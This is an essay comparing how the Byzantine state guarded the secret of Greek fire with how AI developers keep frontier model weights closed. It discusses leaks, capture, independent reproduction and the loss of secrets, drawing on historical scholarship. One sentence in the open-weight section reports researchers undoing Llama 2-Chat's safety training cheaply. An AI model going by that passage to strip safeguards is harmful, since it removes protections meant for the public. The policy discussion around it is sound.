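# Keeping dangerous know-how secret: Greek fire and closed frontier AI models

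## What is being compared, and how a secret can end

Greek fire was a burning liquid that crews of the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s onwards. Nobody today knows for certain what it contained, and the Byzantine state is reputed to have kept the secret for centuries. The companies that now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models let people use them, but do not release the models themselves or fully explain how they made them, partly for commercial reasons and partly because others could use the models to do harm. If a medieval state could guard dangerous know-how for hundreds of years, can AI developers guard theirs, and for how long?

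Writers on AI secrecy have mostly drawn their precedents from the twentieth century: nuclear physics, Cold War export controls, and the copying of software and music. Greek fire does not seem to be among them. Roland Betancourt's *The Secrets We Keep*, a history of Byzantine secrecy, covers the weapon, and Getty's *New Book Explores Secrecy and Production of Knowledge in the Byzantine Empire* (2024) promotes the book as relevant to present-day issues but does not mention AI. The Byzantine case is worth adding because the secret was kept for so long, whereas most modern secrets of comparable importance are less than a century old.

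### Greek fire

Crusaders later gave Byzantine incendiaries the name "Greek fire". The Byzantines themselves wrote of "sea fire" or "liquid fire", among several other terms that Kokoszko and Leszka list in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*. Theophanes the Confessor, a monk writing in the early ninth century, says that an architect named Kallinikos fled from Syria to the Byzantines and made a fire that burned the Arab ships with their crews. His account is short, and he wrote it well over a century after the event. Charles (2026) points out in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire* that Theophanes also has Byzantine ships carrying the spraying apparatus in 671–672, slightly before Kallinikos arrives, so Kallinikos may only have improved an existing weapon.

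The apparatus was the siphon, a pump and bronze tube. In the reconstruction that Kokoszko and Leszka describe, the crew heated the liquid in an airtight container over a brazier, pumped up the pressure, and released the liquid through a swivelling nozzle with a flame at its mouth. The jet probably reached about 15 metres. Haldon's *'Greek fire' revisited* (2006) reports wide agreement that the liquid was petroleum-based and not, as some earlier scholars had thought, related to gunpowder or other explosives. Scholars can still only guess at the exact mixture.

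Charles opens with the popular story that the recipe was so secret that it died with the empire in 1453, but then says that use of the weapon had declined long before, perhaps because the Byzantines lost the technique or the oil. Kokoszko and Leszka take modern ignorance of the composition as proof that the Byzantines kept it from both friends and enemies. This inference is weak, because historians would be just as ignorant today if an Arab or Bulgarian workshop had learned the mixture in the ninth century and left no surviving record of it.

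### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. These models are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a letter, fix a computer program, or look for flaws in a program that an attacker could exploit. Some of their abilities are dangerous if misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

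A model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, with the weights as fixed multipliers. The weights start out random. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. They take up little space. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), has released a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a hand.

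In a closed release, the developer lets people use the model through its own service while keeping the weights secret. Customers send questions to the developer's computers and receive only the answers. The developer can watch how people use the model, refuse requests, block a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once, and give different people different access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes such an arrangement. Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations may use, are the same underlying model. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A developer can also change its mind about whom to give access. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, but opened a model of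 that class to the public in June 2026.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People can then run it on their own machines, where the developer can neither see nor stop them, and train it further to remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, because the copies are already out. The same survey of the debate puts Anthropic and OpenAI on the closed side, and NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face on the open side.

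### Object, recipe and skill

Asking whether someone kept "the secret" of Greek fire, or of an AI model, conflates three things that can each be secret separately.

Both cases involve an object, a recipe and a skill. The object is a siphon with its container full for Greek fire, or a file of weights for an AI model. The recipe is the composition of the liquid and the design of the pump, or the methods and data a developer used to train the model. The skill is knowing how to make and use the thing. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down.

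Open-weight models show that the object can be public while the recipe stays secret. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and much of the code. Users then have the model for good but cannot rebuild it from scratch, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*. Proposals for protecting AI make the same distinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) counts research ideas among the inputs that states should secure and weights among the outputs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) focuses on the recipe, in which it includes both algorithms and valuable training data. It finds a precedent in the American "born secret" rule of 1954, which classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists.

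Skill is harder to define and easier to overlook. The historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, gives the example of steel. Artisans made high-quality steel for centuries and taught their apprentices to do so, although nobody could have stated its composition before crystallography revealed it in the 1920s. They had the skill without a recipe in the chemist's sense. Greek fire probably required both. Crude oil that seeps to the surface soon loses its most volatile parts and becomes thick and hard to light, so Haldon and Byrne, whose work Kokoszko and Leszka summarise, conclude that the Byzantines must have learned to collect it early. A spy who learned only that the ingredient was petroleum would not have known this. The crews also had to heat a flammable liquid under pressure on a wooden ship. No source mentions an accident, which Kokoszko and Leszka take as a sign of good shields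 and good training, though chroniclers may not have recorded accidents.

With AI, the skill belongs to the engineers who have carried out large training runs and know what tends to go wrong. Even using a file of weights takes some skill. Tse and colleagues observe that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

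### Five ways a secret can end

An invented example illustrates all five. Suppose the locksmiths' guild of one town has a pick that opens every lock in the country. The pick is the object, the drawing the locksmiths follow to make it is the recipe, and the touch needed to make and use it is the skill.

A leak is disclosure by someone who knows the secret, as when a journeyman in debt sells the drawing to a burglar. A leak can also happen without a document or a crime, because people take what they know from one employer to the next. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that controls on frontier AI will become largely ineffective because experts will move to the countries that offer the best pay and the most computing power.

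Capture means getting hold of the guarded object itself. Captured Greek fire would run out, and the captors could not make more. Stolen weights would not run out, because a file can be copied without limit. *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, by the security engineer Alec Muffett, compares guarding weights to failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. The comparison holds in that all of these spread as perfect copies, as weights would. But a copied song plays on any cheap device, while a frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware, so far fewer people could use a stolen one.

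In independent reproduction, a rival reaches the same capability through its own work, without the original secret. A smith in another town, who has never met a member of the guild, hears that such a pick exists, takes locks apart for two years and makes one that works. The rumour helped because the smith learned from it that such a pick was possible. A fleet that uses its weapon in battle inevitably reveals the same fact about its weapon, as does a company that sells access to its model. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls somewhere between capture and independent reproduction, because the rival never obtains the weights or the recipe but does not do all the work itself.

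The secret can also stay safe but stop mattering. The lockmakers might add a second bolt that the pick cannot reach, which is a counter-measure, or the burglars might find that a crowbar on the hinges works just as well, which is a substitute. In either case, the guild still has its drawing under guard, but nobody wants it anymore.

Finally, the keepers may lose the secret themselves. Afraid of another indebted journeyman, the guild lets only one master know the last step of the filing, and that master dies of a fever. Kokoszko and Leszka think the Byzantines may have lost Greek fire in a similar way, forgetting how to make it by the very beginning of the thirteenth century.

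The guild's locks, oaths and guards protect against leaks and capture, but they do not stop a stranger from discovering the secret independently or a lockmaker from inventing a better bolt. They also make the secret more likely to be lost, because the surest way to prevent a leak is to tell fewer people. A long-lived secret may therefore have lasted less because of the guards than because the problem was hard or few rivals were trying to solve it.

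### What "lasting" could mean

Whether a secret lasted depends on the test, and at least three are in use, often without anyone saying which.

The strictest test is whether the secret lasts forever. Popular accounts apply this test to Greek fire, and Byzantine rulers seem to have had it in mind too. The tenth-century emperor Constantine VII, whom Charles quotes, set no time limit on the rule against giving the weapon to other nations.

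A more modest test is whether the secret lasts until defences are ready. If the drawing of the guild's pick leaks after all the old locks have been replaced, it does little harm. This is often the natural test for AI, since a model that can find flaws in software is less of a threat once programmers have fixed them. It fits the Byzantines less well, because they used the weapon themselves and had every reason to hope their enemies would never have defences against it. They would have wanted defences only for their own side, in case someone turned the fire on them. Their enemies did eventually find some defences. Kokoszko and Leszka mention ships that kept out of range, or that covered their vulnerable parts with felt or hides soaked in vinegar.

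The remaining test is whether the secret lasts longer than rivals need to reach the same capability on their own. Once a rival has done so, keeping the secret no longer delays that rival. Some of the physicists who first studied nuclear fission reasoned this way. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on security at AI companies, retells how Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to continue the research but withhold the results, for fear that Nazi Germany would learn of them and build a bomb first. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy had no place in physics. Szilard and Teller could hardly have expected to keep a fact of nature from German physicists for good, but they could hope to delay its discovery in Germany.

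To keep the tests apart, let G be how long the guards prevent leaks and capture, R the time until the first rival reproduces the capability, and D the time until defences are ready. A secret lasts for ever if G and R never end. It lasts until defences are ready if G and R are both longer than D, because someone else has the capability as soon as either one ends. It lasts longer than rivals need to reproduce the capability if G is longer than R.

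A secret can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the guild's drawing leaks after two years, a rival smith would have needed five, and every door had new locks after one. The guild has not kept its secret for ever, or even for as long as rivals would have needed, but no house has been robbed. An AI developer could easily be in the opposite position. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open-weight models behind the closed frontier at four months. If a rival also needed four months to match some dangerous capability, and defenders needed a year, the defences would come eight months too late even if the developer's weights never leaked.

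## How the Byzantine state guarded Greek fire

How well the Byzantines kept their secret depends on what the secret was. A traitor needed only to pass on the ingredients if Greek fire was a rare liquid that any soldier could throw, but would have had to reveal much more if it was a fairly ordinary liquid used in an extraordinary machine.

### Kallinikos

Almost everything known about the invention comes from a few lines of Theophanes. In the translation that Kokoszko and Leszka quote, Kallinikos "took refuge with the Romans and manufactured a naval fire" (the Byzantines called themselves Romans). Another translation, by Harry Turtledove, reads as if he had devised the fire before fleeing. Kallinikos came from Heliopolis, now Baalbek in Lebanon, which the Arabs had ruled for more than thirty years, so if he had finished the invention before he left, other people in Arab territory may have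 known something about it. The state could control the secret from the start if he developed it in Constantinople instead.

Theophanes does not say whether Kallinikos contributed the liquid, the means of throwing it, or both. His chronicle mentions ships with siphons before Kallinikos arrives, which makes the question harder to settle, unless Theophanes muddled the order of events in a long war. James Partington, a historian of chemistry, doubted that Greek fire had a single inventor and credited chemists in Constantinople who had inherited the learning of Alexandria.

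Partington was guessing too, but the parts of the weapon have a long history. Thucydides describes a tube on wheels, with bellows behind it, that blew flames at the defenders of Delium in 424 BC. In 550–551 the Persian garrison of Petra, a fortress on the Black Sea, threw pots of naphtha, a light petroleum, at Byzantine siege engines. Byzantine soldiers had faced burning petroleum more than a century before Kallinikos.

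The emperor Constantine VII retold the story in the mid-tenth century in *De administrando imperio* ("On governing the empire"), a handbook for his son, the future Romanos II. In chapter 48, Kallinikos flees from Heliopolis and makes the liquid fire that crews project through tubes, and the Byzantines use it to burn the Arab fleet at Cyzicus, on the Sea of Marmara. Constantine is clearer than Theophanes about the tubes, but he hardly counts as an independent source. He copied from Theophanes elsewhere in the handbook, and its modern editors list Theophanes as a parallel for this passage too.

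### What the liquid was

For a long time the favourite candidate was saltpetre, which would make Greek fire an early form of gunpowder. Supporters such as the nineteenth-century French chemist Marcellin Berthelot relied on descriptions of thunder and thick smoke, and thought that only an explosion could have thrown the flame so far. Kokoszko and Leszka object that there is no evidence that anyone in Europe or the Near East had saltpetre before the thirteenth century, and that Arab writers do not mention it earlier. They add that mixtures containing saltpetre behave quite differently from the weapon in the Byzantine accounts. Haldon dates the last attempt to revive the explosive theory to 1968 and complains that its author, Paszthory, ignored the evidence for petroleum.

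Others proposed quicklime, which heats up violently when wet and so would explain why water did not put the fire out. Both Byzantines and Arabs did use quicklime in war. But a quicklime weapon needs water to ignite, and Byzantine crews did not always supply it. In the *Tactica*, a military manual by Constantine's father, the emperor Leo VI, they pour the fire straight onto enemy decks and throw it in grenades. This passage alone does not rule out quicklime, because a deck at sea is often wet. Experiments that Zenghelis published in 1932 are stronger evidence against it, because they showed that the reaction has little effect in the open sea. Cheronis reported in 1937 that calcium phosphide, which gives off a self-igniting gas in water, also failed to produce anything like the effects in the sources.

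Most scholars now accept that Greek fire was based on petroleum. The Byzantines could get it. In chapter 53 of his handbook, Constantine lists places around the Black Sea and the Caucasus where oil came to the surface, including Tmutorakan, across the strait from Crimea. One Byzantine name for the weapon, "Median fire", also suggests petroleum, because the sixth-century historian Procopius reports that people called naphtha "Median oil", after Media in north-western Iran. Burning crude oil, heated and sprayed under pressure, looks much like the weapon that the sources describe. A tenth-century military treatise calls the fire "sticky", so scholars infer that the makers thickened the oil with plant resin.

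Kokoszko and Leszka regard a ninth-century Latin manuscript, now in Wolfenbüttel, Germany, as the final proof. Its author names naphtha among the materials and describes a furnace at the front of a ship, a copper vessel over it, and a bronze tube like the squirts that boys play with. But in his account the fire is sprayed by Saracens, the Latin name for Arabs and other Muslims. Either he confused the two sides or he had heard of an Arab imitation, and in both cases he is an unreliable source on Byzantine practice. His text still complicates the history of the secret, because someone writing in Latin knew the main ingredient and the outline of the machine within about two centuries of Kallinikos.

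Petroleum itself can hardly have been the secret. Soldiers had used it in war before, anyone near a captured jar could have smelled it, and one of the weapon's names pointed to it. Any secret in the liquid must have been in how the makers chose and treated the oil, or in what they added to it.

### The machine, the ship and the crew

Alex Roland's *Secrecy, technology, and war* (1992, reprinted in 2017) makes the most influential argument that historians had focused too much on the recipe. Roland treats Greek fire as a system of parts that worked only together: the liquid, the apparatus for heating and pressurizing it, the siphon, the ship and the trained crew.

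The Byzantines sprayed Greek fire from the dromon, a fast galley that usually had a siphon in the bow, below a raised fighting platform. When a much larger fleet of the Rus', from what is now Ukraine and Russia, attacked in 941, they mounted extra siphons amidships and at the stern. The jet was so short that the helmsman had to bring the dromon almost alongside its target. The sea had to be fairly calm, and the wind could not be blowing the flame back. Fleet inventories list iron shields against the heat. Nobody has found an aiming device, or any mention of one, so the operator probably pointed the swivelling nozzle by eye.

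Haldon and Maurice Byrne published the standard reconstruction of the apparatus in 1977, and Haldon tested it in 2002 for a British television series. In the 1977 design, the bronze tank held hot fuel under pressure, and even with modern welding the team could not make it safe. They moved the pump between the tank and the nozzle, so that the tank only had to hold the oil while the pump drew it out and forced it through the tube. With crude oil and wood resin, this version produced a flame that was hotter than 1,000 °C and reached about 15 metres.

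*Let Slip the Cogs of War* (Thacker 2003), an *Archaeology* magazine review of the programme, describes a tense collaboration. The team worked from a single twelfth-century picture of the weapon. Haldon wanted historical accuracy, while the technicians wanted to stay safe and suspected that the machine was more dangerous to its operators than to an enemy. It leaked alarmingly, but it burned up a small target boat and did far better than anyone had expected.

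The test showed that a bronze pump and tube, made with materials the Byzantines had, could do what Byzantine writers describe. It is less certain that the Byzantine machine looked like this one. Only two texts explicitly describe the crew heating the liquid before spraying it, and neither is Byzantine. One is the Wolfenbüttel manuscript, which describes a Saracen crew. The other is a half-legendary Norse saga in which the Viking Ingvar meets ships whose crews work a furnace with bellows and shoot fire from a metal tube. If the Byzantines did not heat a sealed tank, the danger that worried the television team came from the modern design. The absence of accidents in the sources would then be less surprising, and weaker evidence of the crews' skill.

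The Greek historian Theodoros Korres rejects the pump. In a 1989 book he accepted that the main ingredient was petroleum but argued that the Byzantines used a catapult to throw it in clay pots. They did throw pots of something similar. But Constantine VII, whose own fleet carried the weapon, twice calls it the liquid fire that comes out through tubes, which is hard to reconcile with a catapult. In a televised test, a catapult throwing glass balls failed to damage the target boat, but the balls held a modern substitute, so the result is weak evidence against Korres.

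Korres's theory would also make it harder to explain how the secret lasted. Every serious enemy of the Byzantines already had catapults. If the weapon needed no other machinery, the whole secret lay in a liquid whose main ingredient was common knowledge, and it is strange that nobody matched it quickly. A pump that held hot oil without leaking, and a crew that could work it in battle, would have been much harder to copy from a description.

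### The answer Constantine gave to foreign envoys

The fullest evidence for deliberate secrecy is chapter 13 of *De administrando imperio*, in which Constantine coaches his son on how to refuse the demands of foreign peoples, especially those of the north. He supplies one speech for refusing imperial robes and crowns, another for refusing Greek fire, and a third for refusing marriage into the imperial family.

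He says that foreigners had often asked him for the fire, and he tells his son to answer that God revealed it through an angel to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor, who died in 337. The angel commanded that only Christians should make it, only in the city they ruled, and that nobody should send it or teach it to any other nation. Constantine the Great then had curses inscribed on the altar of the church against anyone who disobeyed. The offender would no longer be called a Christian, would lose any rank or office, and would be cursed for ever, even if he was the emperor or the patriarch, the head of the Byzantine church. All who feared God were to do their best to kill the offender.

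The speech ends with a cautionary tale about a Byzantine military governor who took an enormous bribe from foreigners and gave them some of the fire. As he was about to enter a church, fire came down from heaven and consumed him. Since then, according to the speech, nobody of any rank has dared even to think of doing the same.

As a security policy, this is quite well designed. The ban on sending covers the object, and the ban on teaching covers the recipe and the skill. The penalties fall on insiders, and the tale illustrates the most likely kind of leak, in which a rich foreigner bribes a well-placed official on a distant frontier. The curse was also meant to bind the emperor himself, which an ordinary law could not do.

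The speech, though, shows what Constantine wanted envoys to hear, and he cannot have believed all of it. He offers foreigners the story of the angel, but in chapter 48 of the same book he tells his son that a refugee, Kallinikos, made the fire more than three centuries after Constantine the Great. If Constantine the Great had no liquid fire, he did not inscribe curses about it on an altar. A later emperor may have done so, or there may have been no inscription.

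The burned governor is doubtful for a similar reason. His story resembles Constantine's story about the crowns, in which an emperor named Leo takes a crown from the church without permission and dies in agony from a carbuncle on his forehead. The editors also compare the fire from heaven with the Second Book of Kings, where it consumes the soldiers sent to fetch the prophet Elijah. A real leak may still lie behind the legend. An emperor who wanted to present the secret as unbroken had no obvious reason to invent a governor who sold it, except to frighten later governors. The story would also have made little sense to its hearers unless governors could get hold of the fire. However, Constantine says that the governor sold some of the liquid, but does not say that he passed on the method of making it.

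### How binding was the ban?

The ban on foreign marriages provides a rough test of how well an altar inscription and a curse could enforce a rule. Constantine VII traces this ban, like the one on sharing Greek fire, to Constantine the Great, who is supposed to have inscribed it on the altar of Hagia Sophia, the main church of Constantinople, with an exception only for the Franks of western Europe. But Constantine VII admits that emperors had broken it. Leo, the emperor with the carbuncle, had married a Khazar, from a people of the steppe north of the Caucasus. More recently, Romanos I had married his granddaughter to Peter, the ruler of the Bulgarians.

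Constantine expects foreigners to bring up the Bulgarian marriage, and his answer is that Romanos was "a common, illiterate fellow" who did not know Roman customs. This was partly a personal grudge, since Romanos was his father-in-law and had kept him from power for about 25 years. But Constantine also repeats the reasons Romanos gave: the marriage freed many Christian prisoners, the Bulgarians were Christians too, and the bride was the daughter of only a junior emperor. Romanos had weighed the ban against a large political gain and found reasons to make an exception.

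An emperor could have argued in the same way for giving Greek fire to a Christian ally. No source records an emperor doing so, although the ban on sharing the fire was no more binding than the ban on marriages. Self-interest is a more likely reason for their restraint. A marriage could secure peace with Bulgaria and do little harm to the empire's military position. Sharing the fire would have given Bulgaria a weapon to use against Constantinople if the peace failed, and the Byzantines could not have taken the knowledge back. The curse probably restrained governors more than emperors, because a governor might have profited personally from selling the secret while the empire suffered the harm.

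The handbook was confidential. Its translator, R. J. H. Jenkins, has no doubt of this, because the early chapters reveal too much about how the empire played its neighbours off against one another. He thought the Pechenegs, a steppe people on whom much of this policy depended, could have used those chapters for blackmail on a huge scale. Later Byzantine writers show no knowledge of the book. Only four manuscripts survive, and the oldest was copied in the late eleventh century by the secretary of the Caesar John Doukas, a member of the ruling elite. Envoys were meant to hear the speech about the angel, but only the heir was meant to read the instruction to give it and the admission that it needed preparing.

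Even in this book, Constantine gave no recipe. He told his son where oil came out of the ground, who had invented the weapon and how to refuse it to foreigners, but not what was in it or how to build a siphon. Perhaps he thought this too dangerous to write down, or perhaps he did not know it or saw no reason for an emperor to know it. Byzantine military manuals also explain when to use the fire but not how to make it. Anna Komnene, a daughter of the emperor Alexios I, describes an incendiary that defenders blew through reeds at the Normans in 1108. Some scholars have taken her account for part of the recipe, but the main ingredient she lists is pine resin, the mixture contains no petroleum, and the defenders did not use a siphon. A rule against writing the recipe down would explain why it is missing from these texts, but so would the loss of most Byzantine workshop and naval records. The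 rule therefore remains an inference.

### Making it only in the capital

Constantine states that the Byzantines were to make the fire only in Constantinople. He attributes the rule to the angel, but there is less reason to doubt it than the rest of the speech, because it was practical and would have helped protect the secret. One workshop was easier to guard than ten, and a spy in the provinces could not watch the makers at work.

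Emperors also had a domestic reason to guard Greek fire, because Byzantine generals often rebelled and some of them had fleets. Provincial fleets rose against the emperor in 727, and in 821–823 a rebel general, Thomas the Slav, attacked Constantinople by land and sea. Both times the central fleet used Greek fire and defeated the rebel ships. The chroniclers do not say that the emperor had deliberately kept the rebels short of it. But an emperor who remembered these battles would have wanted to control the supply himself, regardless of what the Arabs or Bulgarians knew.

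The rule applied only to manufacture. The state sent finished liquid and siphons to the provinces, as the tale of the bribed governor implies, and the Bulgarians captured both in a Byzantine port on the Black Sea. A rebel or an enemy could therefore get the weapon, but would have had trouble replacing the liquid after using it. This limited the damage from a capture, provided that the method did not get out as well.

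### Who knew what

Roland's best-known claim is that the Byzantines kept the method from leaking by dividing the knowledge among specialists. In his account, one group understood the liquid, another the pump, and another how to operate the siphon in battle. An enemy who captured or bribed one specialist would learn only that part of the system.

No Byzantine text describes a policy of dividing knowledge of Greek fire. Roland infers one from the weapon's complexity and from enemies' failure to use the equipment they captured. The inference is reasonable, but the same facts fit at least two other explanations. Metalworkers, oil collectors and sailors had different trades and no particular reason to learn one another's, so the knowledge may have been divided without anyone planning it. Or a captor could have learned the whole method and still lacked a supply of suitable oil or the practice to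 handle it.

The state also could not divide the crews' knowledge beyond a certain point, because the men who operated the siphon had to handle the liquid, work the pump and light the jet. If Haldon and Byrne are right about the heating, the crews also had to judge when the liquid was hot enough. They could have told a captor a great deal about using the weapon and something about how the machine worked, but they would not have needed to know where the oil came from, what the workshop did to it, or how the metalworkers made a pump that did not leak.

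Leo VI spread the knowledge further in the *Tactica*, a manual for generals, where he describes a hand-held siphon that soldiers could use on land or at sea and claims to have invented it. He says it held the same fire as the ships' siphons, though Haldon and Byrne suspect it was a much simpler syringe that squirted unlit liquid. Either way, he was recommending that more soldiers carry the weapon. The Byzantines evidently did not regard its use as the secret, but they had reason to hide how to make it, which relatively few people needed to know.

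George Kedrenos, an eleventh-century chronicler, gives a very different account of those few people. He reports that the descendants of Kallinikos, a family named Lampros, still made the fire in his own day, which would mean that one family had kept the secret for more than 350 years. Most scholars do not believe this. Kedrenos wrote long after the event, he moves Kallinikos's home from Heliopolis in Syria to the Heliopolis in Egypt, and the family's name, which means "brilliant", suits a maker of fire suspiciously well.

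Modern retellings add further measures. Historia, a popular history magazine, says that the men who knew the secret lived as captives and that the state executed anyone who tried to steal the recipe. Chapter 13 doesn't mention captivity. Its closest reference to execution is a call for believers to kill a traitor, which is a threat in a speech to foreigners, not a record of a punishment. The stories of the captive makers and the Lampros family also fit badly with Roland's theory, because both depend on a small group who knew the whole method. If such a group existed, a single defector from it could have revealed the secret, even if the knowledge was divided among everyone else.

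## How the secret of Greek fire faded

World History Encyclopedia, a popular reference site, gives the usual story, that the formula stayed "in Byzantine hands alone for over seven centuries". Seven centuries from the 670s would end in the 1370s, but Charles traces the weapon only to the 1180s, so five centuries is a better figure. The claim that only the Byzantines had the formula is harder to check. Specialists disagree about it, and *Byzantine Warship vs Arab Warship*, a history of the two navies, states that the Arabs eventually learned the secret.

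### A defector and a captured ship

The best-known person suspected of betraying the secret is Euphemios, who commanded the Byzantine fleet in Sicily. He rebelled in the 820s, declared himself emperor, lost Syracuse to former allies, and fled to the Aghlabids, the Arab dynasty that ruled what is now Tunisia. In June 827 the Aghlabids sent seventy or a hundred ships to conquer Sicily, and Euphemios's ships sailed with them. Kokoszko and Leszka mention a theory that he betrayed the secret and that the Arabs learned to use Greek fire in the 830s.

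If so, he did not teach them for long, because Byzantines from the fortress of Enna killed him within about two years of the landing. Nobody knows what became of his crews, who may have gone on serving the Aghlabids. If his ships carried siphons, the Arabs acquired a working weapon, some liquid, and trained sailors willing to demonstrate how to use them. They probably did not learn how to make the liquid, since a naval officer in Sicily would not have needed to know the recipe if the Byzantines really made it only in Constantinople.

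In the same year, the Arabs captured at least one Byzantine fireship intact. Some modern historians date full Arab knowledge of the weapon to that capture, but the fighting that followed gives this view little support. When a Byzantine fleet came to relieve Syracuse in 828, the Arabs tried to sail home, found their way blocked, burned their own ships and escaped overland. A siphon would have been useful against the blockade, but they may have already used up the captured liquid, or one fireship may not have been enough against a whole fleet.

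### Fire on Arab ships

More direct evidence comes from the sack of Thessalonica, the empire's second city, in 904. Ioannis Kameniates, who says he was a priest there and saw the attack, writes that the Arabs blew fire through tubes at the walls and threw vessels full of fire over them. If he is right, at least one Arab fleet was spraying fire decades before Constantine VII wrote that nobody since the burned governor had dared to share the weapon.

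Some historians doubt that the chronicle dates from the period it describes. Livadas (1989), in *Some Questions of Medieval Nautical Technology in Kameniates' "Sack of Thessaloniki" (904AD)*, allows that it may be a reworking from perhaps the fifteenth century, but argues that its core is authentic, partly because it mentions Greek fire and never mentions cannon or gunpowder. This is a reasonable argument that the chronicle was not entirely invented later, but it is weaker evidence for the tubes, because a later editor could have read about Byzantine siphons in older chronicles and attributed them to the Arabs. Livadas also notes how carefully the Arab admiral, Leo of Tripoli, avoided the Byzantine fleet on his way through the Aegean. Leo may have doubted that his weapons were as good as theirs, though a raider has good reason to avoid a battle however well armed he is.

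Vassilios Christides, a historian of Arab seafaring, argues that the Arabs had the complete weapon. In *The Odyssey of the Andalusian Conquerors of Crete* he quotes Ibn Hayyan, an eleventh-century historian from Córdoba, on a fleet of forty ships that left Almería in Muslim Spain to raid the Franks. Half the ships carried marines, and the other half were *harraqat*, which in Christides's translation carried "the Greek fire and maritime implements". Christides concludes that by the tenth century Arab warships were fully equipped to launch the fire, and he criticises Roland for still treating it as a Byzantine secret.

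The passage shows that incendiaries were routine equipment in an Arab fleet, but does not mention a pump or a tube. Arabic writers usually called such weapons *naft*, a word that also means petroleum, and a ship loaded with *naft* could have been carrying jars to throw. Christides himself describes the *harraqa* as a ship that transported liquid fire, comparable to the Byzantine supply ships that accompanied the dromons. If the *harraqa* was a supply ship, the evidence for Arab siphons has to come from the warships it supplied.

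Christides does think that those warships had siphons. He says that around the year 800 the Arabs of the eastern Mediterranean built a galley almost identical to the dromon, about 40 metres long, with two triangular sails, a crew of about 200, a wooden tower amidships and a siphon as its main weapon. Even if he is wrong about the siphon, the similarity of the ships matters for Roland's theory that Greek fire worked only as a complete system. The Arabs already had petroleum and a suitable ship, so they were missing much less of the system than a people without a navy.

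The Wolfenbüttel manuscript, the ninth-century Latin text in which Saracens spray fire from a bronze tube, fits Christides's view better than it first seems. Its author may have confused the two sides, but the places he names suggest that his story did not come from Constantinople. In the translation Kokoszko and Leszka print, he places naphtha in the marshes of "Babilonia", a medieval name for part of Egypt, and a related oil in the rock of Mount Sinai. Both places were under Arab rule. A story about the Byzantine weapon would more probably have mentioned the Black Sea.

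His machine is also simpler than the one Haldon built. It would have needed no large pump or pressurised tank, because a sailor could have filled its squirt-like tube from the heated vessel and pushed the liquid out by hand. Such a device would have been a crude imitation, probably with a short range, but it would explain why a Latin writer and a Greek priest both described Arabs blowing fire through tubes although no Arab fleet had the full Byzantine apparatus.

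### The case against an Arab siphon

In *The Age of the ΔΡΟΜΩΝ* (2006), a long study of the Byzantine navy, John Pryor and Elizabeth Jeffreys accept that the Arabs had incendiaries similar to Greek fire. They think the Arabs delivered them with catapults and grenades and never copied the siphon. Roland takes much the same view. On this account, the secret that lasted was the siphon and how to use it, while the Arabs knew a good deal about the liquid.

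Some of the evidence comes from Ibn Mangli, a military writer in Egypt under the late Mamluk sultans. Muhammad, in *Ibn Manglī between the Arab and Byzantine Worlds*, calls Ibn Mangli's treatise the only complete medieval work on naval warfare. Ibn Mangli used an Arabic translation of Leo VI's *Tactica*, and Pryor and Jeffreys observe that Leo's hand-held siphons baffled its translator. A translator who had seen such siphons on Arab ships should have recognised them. But he may have been a scholar who never went to sea, or he may have worked after the siphon had gone out of use everywhere.

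Christides, in *The Cycle of the Arab-Byzantine Struggle in Crete*, complains that Haldon's 2006 study analyses the Byzantine sources in detail but leaves out the Arabic ones, which contain many descriptions of incendiaries and pictures of men throwing fire. The omission hardly affects Haldon's reconstruction, since he was mainly trying to work out how the Byzantine weapon worked. It matters more when historians use Greek and Latin evidence to claim that the Arabs had no similar weapon.

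Kokoszko and Leszka say that even if the Arabs had the fire, they would have been "incomparably worse" than the Byzantines at using it. They cite no battle in which both sides had it, so this is a guess. They conclude, more cautiously, that nobody can be sure anyone but the Byzantines learned to make the weapon and use it in battle. Given Euphemios, the captured ship and Kameniates, nobody can rule it out either. The most likely history lies between the popular story and Christides's. Arab crews probably sprayed fire on occasion, with captured or simplified equipment, but did not make it the centre of their naval tactics as the Byzantines did.

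### Fire pots and wet hides

The Arabs suffered losses to the siphon, but they had less reason to want one because they had incendiary weapons and protection against fire of their own. The armies of the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Baghdad, had specialist naphtha troops who threw pots of burning petroleum. They also had protective clothing. The Dutch orientalist M. J. de Goeje, whom Christides cites, suggested in 1904 that a story about the caliph Harun al-Rashid's campaign in Asia Minor in 802 arose from the use of clothes treated with talc, a mineral that does not burn.

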